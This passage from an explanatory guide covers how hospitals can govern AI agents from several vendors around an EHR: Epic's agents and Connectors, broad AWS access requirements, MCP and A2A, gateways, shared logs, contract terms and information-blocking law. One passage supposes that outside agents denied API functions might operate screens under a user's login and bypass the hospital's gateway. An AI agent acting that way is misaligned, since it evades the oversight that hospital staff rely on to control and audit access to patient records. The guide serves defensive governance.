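TechTarget attributes the figures to "a recent industry report" and doesn't name the organization that ran or paid for the survey, so readers can't tell whether it stood to gain from the results. The results would suit a company that sells a single AI platform to run alongside the EHR, because they make several vendors look hard to manage and the EHR vendor look slow. A hospital should find out who sponsored the survey before using the figures to justify a purchase. The sample is also so small that, even if the respondents were chosen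 at random, each of the first three figures could be off by 11 or 12 percentage points.

Respondents can want a single partner without wanting it to be their EHR vendor. If everyone answered both questions, at least 46% of respondents (72 + 74 − 100) prefer a single partner and also feel held back by their EHR vendor.

### What one vendor doesn't solve

Agents from one vendor can share the same faults. Suppose the vendor updates its language model overnight, and the new version tends to miss a dose change partway through a schedule. The next morning, the summary agent, the medication agent and the vendor's supervisor agent could all read the apixaban schedule as 10 mg twice a day, and each would confirm the others' mistake.

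A hospital that buys an agent and its checker from different vendors could still get the same model in both. Oracle built a patient portal on OpenAI's models in 2025, and Epic has since partnered with OpenAI to bring ChatGPT into its record system, according to TechTarget's *Athenahealth, Claude team up to let patients query their EHR data*. The hospital has to ask each vendor which model its product uses.

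A single vendor also monitors its own products. Phil Lindemann, Epic's vice president of data and research, told TechTarget that the company would spend more time auditing, tracking and evaluating AI than building it. That is the right priority, but a vendor chooses what to measure and which results to share, and it has an incentive to interpret borderline results favorably. The hospital therefore needs its own evidence, such as results from tests with planted errors and from reviewing a monthly sample of the agents' work. It can also pay an outside company to evaluate the tools. The analytics company SAS does this for other vendors' tools in many organizations, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

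A sensible compromise is to buy most agents from the EHR vendor, because the connections already exist, and keep the registry, a copy of the logs and at least one checker outside that vendor's control. A small hospital may not be able to afford a second supervisor agent, but it can still have a pharmacist test the first one.

### Epic's agents and Connectors

Epic has three named assistants. Art drafts notes and queues orders for clinicians, Penny handles billing and operations, and Emmie is for patients. Epic reported that Penny cut the time to submit medication prior authorizations by 42% at Summit Health in New Jersey. Penny currently produces drafts, but future versions are meant to complete coding and submit appeals independently.

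Art and Emmie can also work together before a visit to compile a list of topics for the doctor, according to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026). This makes the visit easier to prepare, but it also lets a patient-facing agent influence what a clinical agent shows the doctor. Agents from one vendor therefore need rules for passing information to each other just as much as agents from two vendors do.

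Hospitals can build more agents in Epic's Agent Factory. The platform, previewed in March 2026, has a visual builder and lets a hospital give an agent its own policies and knowledge bases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026). By the August rollout, hospitals could also start from 120 ready-made AI features, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*.

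Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) describes two users. Advocate Health has autonomous agents that prepare charts for its inpatient pharmacy and for infusions. ECU Health uses AI summaries in all nine hospitals and saves about 20 hours of chart review a week. These are a vendor's success stories and include no error rates.

On October 21, 2026, Epic announced Connectors, which let its agents find information and perform tasks in outside applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Developers can connect their products to Art, Penny, Emmie and the agents that hospitals build themselves. Much of this is not yet available. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) cites Epic's developers' conference material, which says that tools due in 2027 will link hospital-built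 agents to outside products and that ready-made connectors will be available from March through Showroom, Epic's app marketplace.

Connectors weaken the main argument for a single vendor. If Penny files a request in an insurer's application, the EHR can log what Penny sent, but the insurer's system holds the record of what happened next. A hospital that bought every agent from Epic would still need to join two companies' logs.

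### What Epic discloses about access

Outside software can already connect to Epic through its APIs. *Showing Up in Showroom*, an Epic slide presentation by Berezowitz, describes open.epic as a free, self-service route for developers, with more than 500 FHIR APIs and 150 public APIs of Epic's own. Epic's *Developer Resources* explains how to register an app and test its sign-in. Epic (2026) reports more than 3,700 connected apps.

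Some of these apps are agents. PDS Health, which supports more than 1,100 dental and medical practices, uses a voice agent from PolyAI that lets patients confirm and reschedule appointments in Epic. The agent first rescheduled a real appointment in June 2026, according to PolyAI (2026).

Epic also plans to let outside agents connect through MCP in 2027. Antonia Papajani, who leads its relations with outside developers, announced this at a conference in November but gave no month and didn't specify which functions agents could use. Brendan Keeler, an interoperability specialist at HTD Health, said on the same panel that "MCP is just an API." The new connection will achieve little unless it gives agents useful functions.

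Keeler added that software that operates the ordinary screens can sometimes reach more of a workflow than an API can. Deans reports that Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, considers direct connections faster and cheaper where they exist. They are also easier to supervise. If an EHR vendor offers outside agents too few functions, they may use the screens instead, working under somebody's login and bypassing the hospital's gateway.

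Epic leaves the choice of apps to its customers. On its Showroom page, Epic says it "does not endorse, certify, or validate apps, developers, or their software." Under its developer guidelines, a developer who suspects that an app is misbehaving can ask Epic to suspend it. Because the developer may be the last to notice a problem, the hospital needs its own way to stop the app at once.

The company has been more specific about features than about controls. Lindemann told MedCity News (2026) that Agent Factory gives customers a standard way to try ideas with "existing guardrails and controls". A hospital should get the details in writing:

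| Subject | What Epic has said | What the hospital should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Its own agents work within existing guardrails and controls | Does each agent have its own scopes, and who can widen them? |
| Logs | Agent Factory monitors agents as well as building and running them | Can the hospital export every entry, with the agent and the user both named? |
| Actions in outside apps | Connectors let agents complete tasks there | Whose account does the agent use, and who logs the result? |
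| Outside agents | They can use APIs now, and MCP from 2027 | Which functions will they get, and what will heavy use cost? |

### Oracle and Amazon

Oracle Health sells another major hospital EHR. Its parent company, like Epic, has a product named Agent Factory. Oracle's *Agent Builder* describes how a customer can arrange agents in a hierarchy in which a manager agent delegates work to specialists. But this is a general tool for Oracle's database software, so its features don't show what Oracle Health's agents are allowed to do in a patient's record or what they log there. A hospital that uses Oracle's EHR should ask Oracle Health the questions in the table above.

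In a hierarchy, the manager agent should hold few permissions of its own, because a manager with all of its specialists' access would be as attractive a target as the security audit agent in Maiti's fleet.

Amazon's cloud business publishes more detail about access, and the detail is worrying. In its setup instructions for connecting Amazon Connect Health to Epic, AWS lists these requirements:

- all FHIR release 4 resources enabled
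- all of Epic's private APIs enabled
- a background user account with access to all resources

By comparison, the bed agent in the discharge example needed one scope, `system/Encounter.rs`. If an appointment-booking agent uses an account with access to everything, the EHR will let it read an old psychiatric note. The hospital then depends on limits in Amazon's software, or on its own gateway, to block such access.

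Broad access is convenient because one setup can support every function and staff don't have to work out which missing permission caused an error. But the hospital should ask which resources each function uses and try enabling only those in a test system. AWS also asks customers to test and verify permissions. The hospital's test should include requests the system is supposed to deny.

*Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, OpenAI's instructions for hospitals, leaves more of the decision to an administrator. The administrator creates a draft connection to a test or live version of Epic, then reviews its permissions, its tools and which staff roles may use it before publishing it. This review is a natural time for the hospital to fill in the registry entry, though a hurried administrator could still approve everything.

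### Connecting agents through shared protocols

MCP connects agents to tools and data, and Microsoft notes that it makes the same tools reusable across vendors. Agents from different vendors can pass work to each other using a second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025.

Under A2A, each agent publishes a description of what it can do and how callers must identify themselves. The bed agent could read the medication agent's description and send it a task, such as reporting whether a patient's medicines are ready. The task gets its own identifier, and the medication agent can return a status such as "working" or "completed".

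Neither protocol establishes whether the bed agent should be allowed to ask or whether the answer is correct. "Completed" might mean that a pharmacist has approved the medicines or only that the agent has finished a draft. The hospital has to define the word and require both vendors to use it the same way.

Shared protocols make each connection cheaper to build, and a gateway reduces the number of connections. If eight agents all connect directly to one another, each has seven partners. Multiplying eight by seven counts every connection twice, so the total is:

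8 × 7 / 2 = 28

Eight agents connected through a gateway need only eight connections, one for each agent. Adding a ninth would require as many as eight new direct connections, but only one through the gateway. With three agents, the gateway doesn't reduce the number of connections, since both arrangements need three.

The 28 pairs are a maximum, because many agents don't need to communicate with each other. It also matters who made them. Suppose five of the eight agents come from the EHR vendor, two from a second company and one from a third. Then 11 of the 28 pairs are between agents from the same company, and the other 17 are between agents from different companies.

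With a gateway, the hospital still has to decide which agents may send requests to which others. Either agent in a pair could send a request to the other, so 28 pairs have 56 possible directions. The simplest policy is to block all of them by default and allow the few that the hospital has a reason for.

Vendors may resist this design. PolyAI advertises that its connection to Epic uses "no middleware", which the company says makes conversations faster and faults easier to find. The objection is reasonable, since every extra server can fail. But a hospital's gateway is middleware, so before signing the contract, the hospital should settle whether the vendor will connect through it.

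### What breaks between vendors

Different vendors' products often identify the same user differently. The EHR may list a doctor as user 20417, while the pharmacy company identifies her by an email address and the authorization company sees only the name of the hospital. The hospital can fix this by having staff sign in to every product through its own identity system and by issuing each agent's credentials itself. The gateway can then attach the same two identifiers, one for the agent and one for the user, to every request.

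An organization that accepts identities verified by another company relies on that company's checks. In January 2026, Epic and several health systems sued Health Gorilla, a company that connects others to national record-exchange networks, and some of its clients. They allege that companies used shell firms and fake provider numbers to pose as healthcare providers and obtain nearly 300,000 patients' records. Health Gorilla denies the allegations. One defendant, GuardDog, admitted improper sharing and settled, according to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*.

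Another company, SelfRx, said it didn't know who had taken the more than 100,000 records that Epic had accused it of retrieving. Olsen (2026) reported in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* that Epic has dropped its claims against the company. These disputes concern exchange between organizations, not hospital agents, but they show why a name on a request isn't enough to establish who is taking the records.

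Even when every vendor keeps a log, the hospital may be unable to match their entries. If the pharmacy company's clock is four minutes slow, the medication agent appears to have read the summary before the summary agent wrote it. A shared trace number solves much of this problem. The hospital's gateway can issue that number and log every request, so the hospital has its own copy of whatever passed through the gateway even if a vendor withholds the rest. That copy won't show which documents the vendor's software had already stored or which prompt the agent used.

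Vendors also change their products without warning, as DocuSign did at Rush. Becker's Hospital Review also names Epic and Workday, so choosing a long-standing supplier doesn't prevent this. An agent's software can report its model version with every request, and the gateway can hold requests from a version that isn't in the registry. This works only if the reported version is accurate, so the hospital should also rerun a few fixed test cases each week.

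Safety rules that make sense on their own can conflict. Suppose the medication agent rates risks from 1 to 3 and marks the discharge as a 3, its highest level. The bed agent uses a scale from 1 to 5 and holds a bed only at level 4 or above, so it frees the bed. The gateway can translate between the scales and apply one set of hospital rules.

Letting the strictest rule win isn't always safe, because withholding an anticoagulant for too long can cause a clot. Clinicians need to choose the rule for each kind of action.

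The last weakness is subcontractors. The authorization company may rent its language model from a second firm, run it on a third firm's servers and use a fourth to read faxes. The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from an industry coalition called the Health Sector Coordinating Council, warns that hospitals often can't see these subcontractors. A list of allowed network destinations can expose an unknown subcontractor if the hospital runs the agent itself, but if the vendor runs it, the hospital has to rely on the contract.

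### Contract terms that make the remedies enforceable

Each technical remedy requires the vendor to do something, and the vendor may stop doing it when it becomes inconvenient. A hospital could ask for terms like these:

| Problem | Term | How the hospital can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched identities | The agent uses only credentials that the hospital issues, and each request names the agent and the user | Cancel the credentials in a test system and confirm that the agent stops |
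| Separate or withheld logs | The vendor records the hospital's trace number and hands over complete logs within 24 hours of a request, even after the contract ends | Request the full log of one random discharge every quarter |
| Unannounced changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new model, prompt or tool, and keeps the old version available | Compare the version in the logs with the registry every day |
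| Conflicting rules | The vendor discloses its built-in clinical rules and lets the hospital set the order of priority | Run the same difficult case through every agent |
| Subcontractors | The vendor names every company that handles the data or supplies a model, and binds them to the same terms | Ask for an updated list at each renewal and after any incident |

The hospital should allow shorter notice for urgent security fixes, since a 30-day wait would leave a known weakness open. It also needs a remedy if the vendor breaches the contract. A right to suspend the agent and stop paying for it is probably more useful than a right to sue, because the hospital can act on it the same day.

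In its guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends several similar protections, including advance notice of changes, joint testing and procedures for returning to an earlier model. It also advises hospitals to settle who owns the data and whether the vendor may use it to train AI. One of the guide's two leaders works for Censinet, which sells software for managing vendor risk, but hospitals can follow the recommendations without buying such a product.

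These terms can be hard to get. The guide reports that some vendors insist on one-sided contracts or refuse to sign a hospital's business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires before a vendor can handle patient data. If a vendor won't sign any such agreement, the hospital can't lawfully give its agent access to patients' records. A small hospital may have to join with others to get a large vendor to negotiate the other terms.

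The guide excludes AI that a hospital develops internally. An agent that staff build in Agent Factory is only partly internal, because Epic supplies the platform and the hospital writes the instructions. The contract should therefore specify who tests the agent after a platform update and who pays if the update breaks it.

### Information blocking

An EHR vendor that restricts outside agents may be protecting patients, its own sales or both. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 limits such restrictions by prohibiting information blocking, meaning practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. A practice is allowed if another law requires it or it fits an exception. The rules cover developers of certified health software, exchange networks and healthcare providers.

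A developer breaks the rules if it knows, or should know, that a practice is likely to interfere with information sharing. The health department's inspector general can fine it up to $1 million per violation. A developer found to have blocked information could also lose its certification, according to Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*. That could hurt more than a fine, because hospitals need certified software to avoid lower Medicare payments.

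Suppose the EHR vendor's own medication agent can create draft prescriptions, but the vendor refuses to let the pharmacy company's agent do the same. HHS has interpreted "use" of health information to include writing as well as reading, so the refusal could count as interference. The vendor might rely on the security exception, but it would have to show that the restriction addresses a particular security risk, goes no further than necessary and applies to everyone consistently. A limit of 100 requests a minute for all agents, including the vendor's own, would be easier to defend than one that affects only competitors.

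Price can also restrict access. The rules allow reasonable fees based on the vendor's costs, but not fees that depend on whether the customer is a competitor.

The definitions don't mention AI agents. In December 2025, as part of the HTI-5 rule, HHS proposed stating explicitly that access and use can be automated, including by autonomous AI. Until such a change takes effect, an agent's developer has to argue from the general wording.

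Current lawsuits challenge Epic's control over records, but not its treatment of AI agents in hospitals. The Texas attorney general sued Epic in December 2025, alleging that it monopolizes the EHR market (Landi, 2025, *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*). In March 2026, a disability group and two individuals filed a class action accusing Epic of making it hard for patients to assemble their records for benefit claims.

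Epic asked the court in May to dismiss the class action. The company argues that individuals can't sue under the information-blocking rules, that antitrust law doesn't require it to design products to help competitors, and that healthcare providers control access to the records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic files motion to dismiss disability access lawsuit*. If the court accepts the first argument, a company whose agent is shut out will probably have to complain to HHS or sue under a different law.

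Some companies accuse Epic of acting as a gatekeeper. LlamaLab (2026), which is a defendant in the Health Gorilla case and denies wrongdoing, used that word in February. At the November panel, Howard rejected the role and said that patients and health systems decide which applications connect to their information.

Patients can bring in agents that the hospital never selected. TechTarget reported that the EHR vendor athenahealth lets patients connect their records to Anthropic's Claude, choose what to share and withdraw access later. The hospital has no contract with a patient's own assistant and can't demand its logs, so it has to enforce its own limits where the assistant connects.

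Howard's position suggests a useful contract term for agents that the hospital does choose. The EHR vendor would agree to let any other agent the hospital approves use any function that the vendor's own agents use, under the same security rules and at a published price.
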